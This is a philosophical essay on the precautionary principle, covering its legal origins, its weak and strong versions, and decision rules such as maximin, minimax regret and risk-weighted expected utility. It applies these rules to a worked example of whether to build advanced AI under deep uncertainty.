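# The precautionary principle and AI development: deciding under deep uncertainty, alone and together

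## What the precautionary principle says, and what deep uncertainty is

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with threats that are serious but unproven. Under the milder versions, scientific uncertainty about such a threat does not justify inaction. Under the stronger ones, someone must act on a plausible threat before it is proven. The principle developed in German environmental law, and since the 1980s states have written it into agreements on issues from chlorofluorocarbons to climate change.

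Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same kind of decision. Frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, must decide whether to build more capable ones. Experts disagree about how large the benefits would be and about whether such systems could cause a catastrophe, for example if humans lost control of them or if they helped small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. No experiment can settle either question yet, because the systems do not exist.

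### From German clean-air law to the treaties

"Precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, where *Vorsorge* means roughly care or provision for the future. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, in a chapter of *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), traces the principle to German social and legal thought of the 1930s and to the idea of good household management, in which the individual, the economy and the state manage change together. According to Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, German legislators put the *Vorsorgeprinzip* into clean-air legislation in the 1960s and 1970s, and it appeared in English-language documents from 1982.

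In *Precautionary principle* (2021), Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, distinguishes precaution from danger prevention. Danger prevention applies when environmental damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, while knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or causes of the damage is still incomplete. The state then needs only plausible or serious indications of a threat to act, and its response may range from gathering information to a ban.

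International bodies adopted the idea in the 1980s and soon began to require less evidence. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states declared that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary before "absolutely clear" scientific evidence had established a causal link. By 1990 they were promising to act against persistent, toxic and accumulating substances even where no scientific evidence proved a link. Both declarations covered only a narrow class of substances, chosen for their harmful properties, which makes the change less reckless than it sounds.

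### Three texts compared

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, is among the most quoted versions of the precautionary principle. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, a state may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still argue that the damage would not be serious, that the measure costs too much, or that it lacks the means, since states need to apply the principle only "according to their capabilities". The version in the Convention on Biological Diversity of the same year leaves out the words about cost.

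The Wingspread Statement came out of a meeting in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an organisation that links science with the public interest, brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave the victims to prove the damage afterwards. Under their version, precautionary measures "should be taken" whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The harm does not have to be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The participants asked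 for an open and democratic process that looks at all the alternatives, including no action, rather than for automatic bans.

Two years later, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials must first identify the possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but the data are too sparse or inconclusive to determine the risk. The response is then a political decision, which may be a ban, a research programme, a public warning or no action. Any measure must be proportionate to the society's chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with what regulators do in similar cases. Officials must also examine its costs and benefits and review it as the science develops. They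 should keep it in force for as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk too high, rather than for a fixed period.

One of the European Commission's instructions, which bears directly on AI, is that officials should take due account of scientific advice that only a minority of scientists support, provided that the minority is credible. Under this instruction, disagreement among qualified experts does not justify setting a threat aside until the majority accepts it. The instruction does not settle who counts as credible, which is disputed in the AI debate.

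### The weak claim, the strong claim and the burden of proof

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in wording but share a structure, which legal scholars and philosophers have worked out over some decades. Each has a knowledge condition (how well supported the threat must be), a harm condition (how bad it must be) and a recommended precaution (what should then be done). The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these parts the "tripod" and treats each as adjustable. One version would ban any activity that might possibly do irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then require only that people switch to an alternative if a feasible one exists. A person could accept either version and reject the other without contradiction.

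People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different claims in mind. The table separates the three most important ones and shows how each applies to AI.

| Claim | Knowledge condition | Harm condition | Recommended precaution | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Anything short of certainty | Serious or irreversible | None in particular; uncertainty alone may not justify delay | A government may not decline to regulate merely because nobody has proved the danger |
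| Strong: uncertainty requires action | A scientifically plausible threat | Serious | Measures that prevent or reduce the harm | Given a plausible path to catastrophe, developers must slow down or add safeguards |
| Shifted burden of proof | Nobody has shown safety to the required standard | An activity of a kind that could do serious harm | No permission until the proponent has shown safety | A developer may not train or release a system until it has made the case for its safety |

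There is some evidence that policymakers overlook the weak claim in practice, though critics call it trivial because no sensible person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001), a collection of case studies of hazards from radiation to asbestos, reports that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm helped to delay preventive action in most of the cases. A rule about evidence cannot fix a lack of political will, which, according to the report's preface, seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

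The strong claim has more content than the weak one, but it also faces the more serious objection that it is incoherent, because precautions carry dangers of their own. The European Commission's version doesn't fit either label neatly. The Commission rejects uncertainty as a justification for inaction but allows that doing nothing may be the right response, so its position on the duty to act is close to the weak claim. However, the Commission demands far more on method than Principle 15 does.

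Shifting the burden of proof is separate from either claim, although the Wingspread participants joined it to the strong one. Who bears the burden determines whether an activity can continue until critics show harm or must wait until its proponents show safety. European law already puts the burden on proponents of drugs, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before they reach the market. The European Commission declined to make this a general rule and left it to be decided case by case. In German law, the state must first point to substantiated indications of a threat, and whoever causes the threat must then refute them.

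As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, the proponent has to meet a threshold, and the argument is then about where to put it. People often mistake this for a demand to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would stop nearly everything. The encyclopedia adds that a firm has reason not to look for dangers if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, and that requiring the firm to show safety gives it reason to investigate. This seems to carry over well to AI, where the developer has the model, the training data and the staff who know both, and outsiders can test only what the developer lets them reach. Setting the threshold is much harder for a system unlike any earlier one than for a pesticide, which toxicologists can assess with standard tests and compare with a long record of similar chemicals.

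### A rule of procedure, of choice or of evidence

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of rule the principle is. Some read it as a rule of choice, which picks an option. Several authors, for instance, have proposed that precaution means maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The precautionary principle can be read as a rule about what a decision-maker should accept as true, or treat as true for now, given the evidence. A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false alarms, to keep false claims out of the body of knowledge. A regulator may have more reason to worry about missed dangers. Toxicologists apply this preference by default when they take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose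 for people. Similarly, if a test of whether an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen is ambiguous, the developer could treat the model as capable until a better test indicates otherwise.

Critics of this reading object that habitually discounting reassuring evidence will distort people's picture of the world over time. The usual reply is to discount such evidence only in regulation, where the aim is to avoid harm, and not in research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to Stephen John and Martin Peterson, among others. The European Commission makes a different distinction, assigning the precautionary principle to those who manage risks and warning against confusing it with the caution that scientists apply in assessing data. Both distinctions are hard to maintain for AI, because the same laboratory often does the research, runs the safety tests and decides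 on the release.

The precautionary principle can be read as a procedural rule, which constrains how people reach a decision without dictating the result. Steel bases his account on a rule of this kind, the meta-precautionary principle, under which uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. It is "meta" because it is a rule about which decision rules are acceptable. When a regulator limits arsenic in drinking water, for example, the principle excludes any method of setting the limit that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, but it does not determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

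Suppose an agency's rule is to restrict a chemical once scientists agree that it causes more than one death per million users. If the scientists cannot agree, the agency is paralysed and the chemical stays on sale, so anyone who profits from it has an interest in prolonging the disagreement. A rule to halt AI development once experts agree that the probability of catastrophe exceeds some figure would have the same defect in a worse form, because the most informative evidence might come only from the systems the rule was supposed to govern.

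The meta-principle alone does not require protection. A policy of permitting everything satisfies it, because that policy needs no knowledge and so uncertainty cannot paralyse it. A calculation from the decision-maker's own best guesses also satisfies it. To secure protection, Steel has to add the tripod and a requirement that precautions be proportionate to the threat. He wants the combined principle to serve as a rule of procedure, choice and evidence.

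### Risk, Knightian uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

All of these versions concern "uncertainty", a word that covers several different conditions. In decision theory, "risk" means that the possible outcomes have known probabilities. A gambler who bets on one number at a European roulette wheel has one chance in 37 of winning, and knows enough to judge the bet without knowing where the ball will land.

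Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach meaningful probabilities to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die either way. The treatment would also do some harm to the land animals that drink the water. The authorities know the possible outcomes but not how likely each group of scientists is to be right.

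Ignorance of outcomes is worse than ignorance of their probabilities, because the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. When manufacturers began to make chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, nobody had considered that they might cause a hole in the ozone layer. The first warning came in 1974. The European Environment Agency treats asbestos as the same kind of surprise, but that is hard to reconcile with its own date of 1898 for the first clear and credible warning. From then on, the failure was in how people responded to the warning. More research and long-term monitoring are a remedy for ignorance, but they do little when people have heard a warning and set it aside.

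Deep uncertainty, the broadest of these terms, describes a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the payoffs or even the full list of outcomes. The development of advanced AI involves all three problems. Experts give very different probabilities of catastrophe, they disagree about how to weigh a catastrophe against cured diseases and faster economic growth, and few would claim to know everything a system more capable than its makers might do. Disagreement is enough for deep uncertainty, even if every party feels sure. If one confident expert tells a government that the risk of catastrophe is negligible and another says catastrophe is likely, the government has no agreed probability to act on.

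Deep uncertainty is less than total ignorance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people facing a practical decision typically have some vague sense of how likely the outcomes are, but not enough to assign precise probabilities. Most judgments about AI seem to be like this, so a decision rule that ignored vague knowledge would discard useful information.

### Expected value and its missing inputs

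The standard method for decisions under risk is to compare expected values. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agency must decide whether to license a new pesticide. If the pesticide is harmless, it brings a benefit of 100 units; if it poisons the groundwater, the loss is 1,000. Staying with the old pesticide is worth 20 for certain. Trials put the chance of poisoning at 5 per cent, so the expected value of the licence is

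0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 95 − 50 = 45.

Since 45 is more than 20, the agency should grant the licence. At a 10 per cent chance of poisoning, the sum becomes 90 − 100 = −10, and it should refuse. The answer changes at about 7.3 per cent, where both options are worth 20. This threshold depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the agency should refuse at any probability above roughly 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,250.

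For AI, almost none of these inputs is available in a form that the parties accept. Systems more capable than people have never existed, so there is no record of how often their arrival ends badly, and people can only argue about what evidence from present systems implies for later ones. The size of the loss depends on whether "catastrophe" means a very large accident or the end of humanity, and on how much one values the future generations that extinction would prevent. The benefits are also speculative. Even the value of holding back, which was a safe 20 in the pesticide case, is unknown because it depends on what other developers do.

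A defender of expected value can correctly reply that anyone who has to choose can state a personal probability, as people do when they bet on elections, and calculate with it. But when the possible loss is very large, the answer changes at a very small probability, as in the example above, and people are worst at telling very small probabilities apart. Two careful experts whose guesses lie on either side of 1 in 1,250 will reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation, and neither has data that would change the other's mind.

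### Whom the texts address

In the pesticide example, a single agency decides, and the groundwater does not behave differently in response. The precautionary texts share these features. German law gives the duty of precaution to the state, which can bind every polluter in its territory. The European Commission wrote for institutions that can set one rule for a whole market, and it measured the costs of action and inaction to the Community as a whole. The Wingspread participants called on corporations, governments, scientists and other individuals to be careful, each in its own affairs.

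The Rio Declaration addresses many states at once, but it assumes they will act together. The states that adopted it agreed to cooperate "in a spirit of global partnership" and to base measures on global problems, as far as possible, on international consensus. They also foresaw that a harmful activity might move from a strict country to a lax one, and agreed in Principle 14 that states should cooperate to prevent it. None of these texts sets out what a state or company should do if it holds back and its rivals go ahead.

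## Choosing when no probabilities can be given

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same choice. Suppose a single authority controls all AI development, so nobody else can go ahead if it holds back. It can build much more capable systems now or hold back for the time being. It does not know whether people could control the new systems.

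| | Advanced AI proves controllable | Advanced AI proves uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 60 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative and represent how much the authority values each outcome. If advanced AI is controllable, holding back delays its benefits and loses some of them, so holding back is worth 60 instead of 100. If it is uncontrollable, there are no benefits to lose, and holding back is worth 0 because it only avoids the catastrophe. The table leaves out anything the authority might learn by waiting.

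### The probability that decides the matter

Let *c* be the chance that advanced AI proves uncontrollable. The expected values are

proceed: 100(1 − *c*) − 1,000*c* = 100 − 1,100*c*

hold back: 60(1 − *c*) + 0*c* = 60 − 60*c*.

They are equal when 1,040*c* = 40, which makes *c* about 3.8 per cent. The authority should proceed if *c* is below that figure and hold back if it is above.

Nobody has data that would show whether the true figure is above or below 3.8 per cent. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. He doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer, including people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

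Another legal scholar, Daniel Farber (2012), explains in *Uncertainty* that such numbers are hard to get even in fields with plenty of data. In systems with strong feedback, extreme outcomes are often more common than a bell curve would suggest, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Extreme events are still rare, so the data contain few or none of them, and analysts cannot tell how fat the tail is. Farber draws on the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that even if the tail is really thin, analysts who cannot estimate it precisely have to act as though it might be fat.

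Some economists deny that there is a problem. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, about cars and strangers for instance, and that nobody should base policy on a number merely because someone's behaviour implies it. This seems right, but if the authority accepts the table and proceeds, it is still acting as if *c* were below 3.8 per cent, whether or not it names a figure.

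One option is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. With *c* at 50 per cent, proceeding is worth −450 and holding back is worth 30, so the authority holds back. Sunstein rejects this "principle of insufficient reason" as arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. The answer also depends on how one counts the possibilities. An analyst who listed thirty ways for control to succeed and one way for it to fail would put *c* at 1 in 31, or about 3.2 per cent, and proceed.

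### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin needs no probabilities. The worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000 and the worst outcome of holding back is 0, so the authority holds back. It would do the same if proceeding were worth a million in the good case, or if everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion.

Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would choose this way. Sunstein thinks the objection fails when people know nothing about the probabilities, because it relies on knowing them. He grants it some force under what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know that the probability lies within a certain range. Suppose the authority knew only that *c* was between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. Proceeding would have an expected value above 99 anywhere in that range, against about 60 for holding back, but under maximin the authority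 would still have to hold back.

Under minimax regret, the authority chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available result. If AI proves controllable, proceeding is best, so holding back has a regret of 100 − 60 = 40. If AI proves uncontrollable, holding back is best, so proceeding has a regret of 1,000. The largest regret is therefore 1,000 for proceeding and 40 for holding back, so the authority holds back.

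The two rules agree here but can easily conflict. Suppose losing control had a payoff of −10 instead of −1,000. The authority would still hold back under maximin, because the worst outcome would be 0 for holding back and −10 for proceeding. It would proceed under minimax regret, because the largest regret would be 10 for proceeding and 40 for holding back. Steel points out that various authors have proposed each rule as the meaning of the precautionary principle, and that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

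Minimax regret also has the defect that a new option can reverse the authority's choice between the existing two, even if the authority rejects the new one. Suppose someone suggests a crash programme worth 2,000 if AI proves controllable and −3,000 if it does not. The authority rejects it because its largest regret is 3,000. But while the programme is on the list, the largest regret is 2,000 − 60 = 1,940 for holding back and 2,000 − 100 = 1,900 for proceeding, so the authority switches from holding back to proceeding. This matters in practice because enthusiasts can always describe a more spectacular programme.

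### Weighing the worst case against the best

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise based on a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes. Let α be the weight on the worst outcome, so that a higher α means more pessimism. Proceeding is then worth −1,000α + 100(1 − α), and holding back is worth 60(1 − α). If the authority weights the two outcomes equally, proceeding is worth −450 and holding back is worth 30, so it holds back. It proceeds only if α is below about 3.8 per cent.

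This is the same threshold as for expected value, because both options in the table do worst in the same circumstances, so α plays the same part in the calculation as *c*. But *c* is a claim about the world, which evidence could support or undermine, while α is an attitude. Someone who puts *c* at 3 per cent may therefore be mistaken, whereas setting α at 3 per cent can be criticised only as rash.

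Farber adapted this approach for public policy as the "α-precautionary principle". Officials have to decide what the best and worst outcomes are that are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing the two. Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that asking them openly keeps experts from hiding value judgments in technical analysis. An oversight agency could also publish a standard value of α, so that one department is not much more pessimistic than another without a reason.

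Farber's main example is climate change. If doing nothing would cause harm H<sub>W</sub> in the worst case and H<sub>B</sub> in the best, he counts its cost as αH<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)H<sub>B</sub>. For the worst case he takes the collapse of the world economy, which he values at $1,000 trillion, and for the best case he assumes that warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion. Even a very optimistic government with an α of 0.01 would then put the cost of doing nothing at 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion. (Farber seems to have slipped in converting his source's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> dollars, which is $10,000 trillion. The corrected cost is about $99 trillion, which only strengthens his case.)

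He reaches a milder conclusion about nanotechnology, because its potential benefits are also extraordinary. He would pay for safety research and, until more is known, restrict uses that might expose the public, but he would not delay research and development.

Advanced AI may combine a worst case as bad as that of climate change with a best case at least as good as that of nanotechnology, so the decision depends heavily on which extreme scenarios the authority admits. If it raises the loss in the table from 1,000 to 100,000, it will proceed only if α is below 0.04 per cent. If it instead keeps the loss at 1,000 and raises the benefit of proceeding to 100,000, it will proceed unless α is above 99 per cent. Farber's requirement that both scenarios be plausible therefore affects the decision much more than the choice of α does.

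### The lowest expected value in a range

The Hurwicz rule, like maximin, makes no use of partial knowledge about probabilities, but another rule does. Under this rule, the authority works out each option's expected value at every probability the evidence allows, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose that credible estimates of *c* run from 1 to 20 per cent. The expected value of proceeding is 89 at 1 per cent and −120 at 20 per cent, while that of holding back is 59.4 and 48. The authority compares −120 with 48 and holds back.

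Both options do worse as *c* rises, so only the highest credible estimate matters. If the estimates ran from 1 to 3 per cent, the authority would compare 67 with 58.2 and proceed. Adding one credible expert with an estimate of 5 per cent would change the comparison to 45 against 57 and reverse the decision. Whoever decides which experts are credible therefore has a great deal of power. The European Commission left open who counts as credible when it told officials to take account of credible minorities.

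A less pessimistic authority could weigh the lowest expected value against the highest, much as Hurwicz did with outcomes. For the range from 1 to 20 per cent, it would hold back if it gave the lowest value more than about 15 per cent of the weight. If the whole range lies on one side of the breakeven point of 3.8 per cent, the authority needs no special rule. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis where possible. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $150 million to $5 billion is worth having, whatever the probabilities within that range.

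People who judge options by their lowest expected value prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. In the standard example, one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a draw from the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black.

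*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) argues that anyone with such preferences will give up something they could have kept, for no gain, in some sequence of choices. Suppose Anna has these preferences and will learn tomorrow whether the balls drawn from the two urns match in colour.

1. If the balls match, a ticket on red from the known urn pays exactly when a ticket on red from the unknown urn pays, so Anna has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of black.
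2. If the balls do not match, a ticket on red from the known urn pays exactly when a ticket on black from the unknown urn pays. So if Anna still prefers the known urn for red, she must prefer the unknown urn for black.
3. For at least one colour, therefore, Anna prefers the known urn today although she can foresee that she will not prefer it tomorrow, whatever she learns.

Roughly, a trader could charge Anna a small fee to exchange her ticket for the one she prefers today, then exchange it back tomorrow. The argument applies to people who know what choices lie ahead, and it needs only weak assumptions about how they reason. It doesn't work against plain maximin, but that is little reason to favor the rule. Every ticket might win nothing, so someone who follows maximin has no preference between the urns.

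A government is unlikely to meet such a trader, so it is unclear how much this problem should trouble it. But decisions about AI come in a series, with test results in between. An authority that paid for a precaution today, knowing it would no longer want it after the next test whatever the result, would waste money in the same way as Anna.

### Maximin for special cases

Maximin is easier to defend if people use it only in special circumstances, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in an influential 2006 paper. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example, in which option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems wise to choose B.

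Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. On this view, the decision-maker should follow maximin when three things are true:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the decision-maker cares little for what might be gained above the minimum that the precaution secures;
- the alternatives have outcomes that the decision-maker can hardly accept.

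Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. Steel states the conditions a little differently and also requires that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe, which is hard to meet.

Steel complains that these conditions make the decision easy. Suppose holding back were worth 99 instead of 60 if AI proved controllable, so that caution meant giving up almost nothing. The largest regret of holding back would be 1, against 1,000 for proceeding. Holding back would also have the higher expected value, unless the chance of catastrophe was below about one in a thousand. Rules that conflict in other cases agree in this one, so it gives little guidance on which to follow when caution means giving up 40, or 400. Steel concludes that Gardiner's rule avoids incoherence but is arguably trivial.

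This seems a fair criticism of the rule's usefulness to policymakers. Gardiner could still reply that even an uncontroversial case helps answer critics who think precaution is never rational. He also thought his conditions fitted real disputes, including those over climate change and genetically modified crops. He believed the world economy could manage the large costs of stabilising emissions. Sunstein denies that people can care little about more expensive energy and the poverty it would probably cause, and says the crops example now looks badly out of date. For AI, the condition about gains is probably the hardest to meet, since many people care a great deal about the benefits that holding back would delay.

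In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), the philosopher Mariam Thalos rejects the search for a core. She argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

All these rules are for cases where probabilities are missing. But the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Two people can therefore agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and still disagree about whether to choose the safer option.

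Her rule is to maximise risk-weighted expected utility (REU), where utility is a measure of how much a person values an outcome. Put an option's outcomes in order from the worst, x<sub>1</sub>, to the best, x<sub>n</sub>. Then

REU = Σ<sub>i=1…n</sub> r(P<sub>i</sub>) × [u(x<sub>i</sub>) − u(x<sub>i−1</sub>)],

where u(x<sub>i</sub>) is the utility of outcome x<sub>i</sub>, P<sub>i</sub> is the probability of getting x<sub>i</sub> or something better, and u(x<sub>0</sub>) is set at 0. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. With only two outcomes the formula becomes

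REU = u(worse) + r(probability of the better) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

You start with the value of the worse outcome, since you will get at least that much, and add the possible improvement multiplied by r(p). If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 40 per cent chance of an improvement counts for only 16 per cent.

Suppose the authority knows that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 3 per cent. Ordinary expected value favours proceeding, by 67 to 58.2. With r(p) = p², however, the values are

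proceed: −1,000 + 0.97² × 1,100 ≈ 35

hold back: 0 + 0.97² × 60 ≈ 56,

and the authority holds back. The threshold falls from 3.8 per cent to about 1.9.

Part of the case for such a theory comes from the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which most people choose in ways that expected utility theory rules out. Buchak's theory allows for these preferences. But Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, that the way people actually choose may have no bearing on how they ought to choose.

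Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well. Her example shows another weakness. In a simplified model of climate policy, unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise bring them 500. Limiting emissions lowers the chance of disaster to 1 per cent but otherwise brings them nothing. The worst outcome is the same under both policies, so maximin gives no reason to limit emissions. Expected value favours unrestricted emissions, at −25 against −100. With r(p) = p<sup>2.5</sup>, the values are roughly −764 for unrestricted emissions and −248 for limits, which favours limits. Maximin's indifference to the probability of disaster matters for AI, where holding back might make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

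Buchak thinks that when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they do not know, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. A car pool driver who finds the seat belts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to make them late by fixing the belts first. Buchak admits that she cannot explain why passengers may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. If she is right, the principle applies with some force to frontier developers, who take risks for billions of people without asking them.

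A person can be averse to bad outcomes without being averse to unknown probabilities, and vice versa. Buchak (2023) explains in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that an attitude to risk concerns how much weight to give an outcome whose probability is known, while an attitude to ambiguity concerns what to do when the probability itself is in doubt. Suppose credible estimates of *c* run from 1 to 20 per cent, and better tests then establish that it is 3 per cent. An authority that held back only because the probability was unknown will now proceed, but one that uses r(p) = p² will still hold back. An authority with both attitudes can calculate the REU at each probability in the range and take the lowest.

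In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that aversion to bad outcomes is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, but this is doubtful for AI. She tentatively suggests that reasonable caution gives the worse half of the outcomes at most about five times the weight of the better half, which is close to r(p) = p<sup>2.5</sup>. In the table, that lowers the threshold only from 3.8 to about 1.6 per cent. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than this, so how the authority handles the disagreement will usually matter more than its attitude to risk.

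The rules also differ in what the authority has to supply before it can use them.

| Rule | What the authority must supply, besides the payoffs | When it proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | One probability of catastrophe | Probability below 3.8% |
| Maximin | Nothing | Never |
| Minimax regret | A full list of options | Never, with only these two options |
| Hurwicz; Farber | A degree of pessimism, α | α below 3.8% |
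| Lowest expected value | A range of credible probabilities | Top of the range below 3.8% |
| Buchak, with r(p) = p² | One probability and an attitude to risk | Probability below 1.9% |

Sprenger argues in *Environmental Risk Analysis* that precaution involves more than decision rules, and that a precautionary policy has to be robust. Holding back does well by that standard here, because the authority would choose it under every rule unless it was either confident that the chance of catastrophe was small or extremely optimistic. But all the rules use the same four payoffs, and different payoffs could lead the authority to proceed under every rule.

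### Where worst-case rules break down

Sunstein has become more guarded about maximin. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), he called it an appealing rule whenever there is uncertainty, especially for extremely bad outcomes. In his 2024 essay, he still considers strong measures reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those that AI might cause, but he describes three situations in which eliminating the worst case is a poor policy.

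The precaution may require great sacrifices. To eliminate the worst case for every possible pandemic, people might have to stay at home indefinitely. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many hazards, some of which might be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, while others are very bad and may have a 90 per cent chance of happening. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on one potential catastrophe and have nothing left for the harms that are very likely.

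The precaution may also eliminate what Sunstein calls "miracles". Maximin ignores the best outcome, so it ranks a technology that might cure most diseases no higher than one that might improve video games if their worst cases are equally bad. Sunstein proposes that regulators roughly weigh costs and benefits without probabilities, asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year and at worst would lose $10 million, they may reasonably allow it even if they know nothing about the probabilities.

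This requires them to be able to say roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Maximin requires less, but it also fails if people cannot agree which outcome is worst. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, identifies this as one of four limits of maximin as a version of the precautionary principle. It applies to AI whenever people disagree about, for example, whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a war that killed a billion people. The table avoids the difficulty by putting every outcome on one scale.

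Another limit, according to Hansson, is that it is hard to decide in a principled way which scenarios count as possible. A decision-maker has to exclude far-fetched ones, because otherwise almost every option has an absurdly bad worst case.

The result can also depend on how people frame the decision, and Hansson warns that local caution may add up to global incaution. Steel discusses Per Sandin's example of a surgeon who gives a patient antibiotics before an operation as a precaution against infection. If all surgeons do this for all patients, they may breed resistant bacteria and leave everyone less safe.

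Hansson's remaining limit is that precaution has to apply to the precautionary measure as well as to the activity it restricts. This is close to Sunstein's third worry, that a precaution may create uncertain dangers of its own. Suppose that advanced AI, if controllable, would have stopped a pandemic as deadly as the catastrophe in the table. The worst outcome of holding back is then also −1,000, so under maximin the authority has no reason to prefer either option.

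## The objection that precaution forbids every option

A precaution that could itself end in catastrophe is a problem for the precautionary principle as a whole, and not only for maximin. Critics have built an argument on it, which Steel calls the dilemma objection:

1. The principle is either weak, so that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, or strong, so that people must take precautions against any serious and scientifically plausible threat.
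2. The weak version is true, but no reasonable person denies it, so it gives no guidance.
3. The strong version applies to precautions as well as to the activities they restrict.
4. Precautions usually carry serious and plausible threats of their own.
5. So under the strong version, people may neither continue the activity nor take the precaution.

Step 2 has some force. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a government that does nothing about a threat still complies with Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. But the weak version does rule out a common argument against regulation, and most of the dispute is about the strong version.

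### Dangers on both sides

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, takes the strong version of the principle to require regulation whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment has at least minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this version gives regulators no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

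Restrictions can do harm. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. When Sunstein wrote, estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, and he did not vouch for any of them. On the lowest estimate, a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, costing $200 million a year, could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. That limit might save as few as six lives, but keeping the laxer one might lead to more than 100 deaths, so the strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid both.

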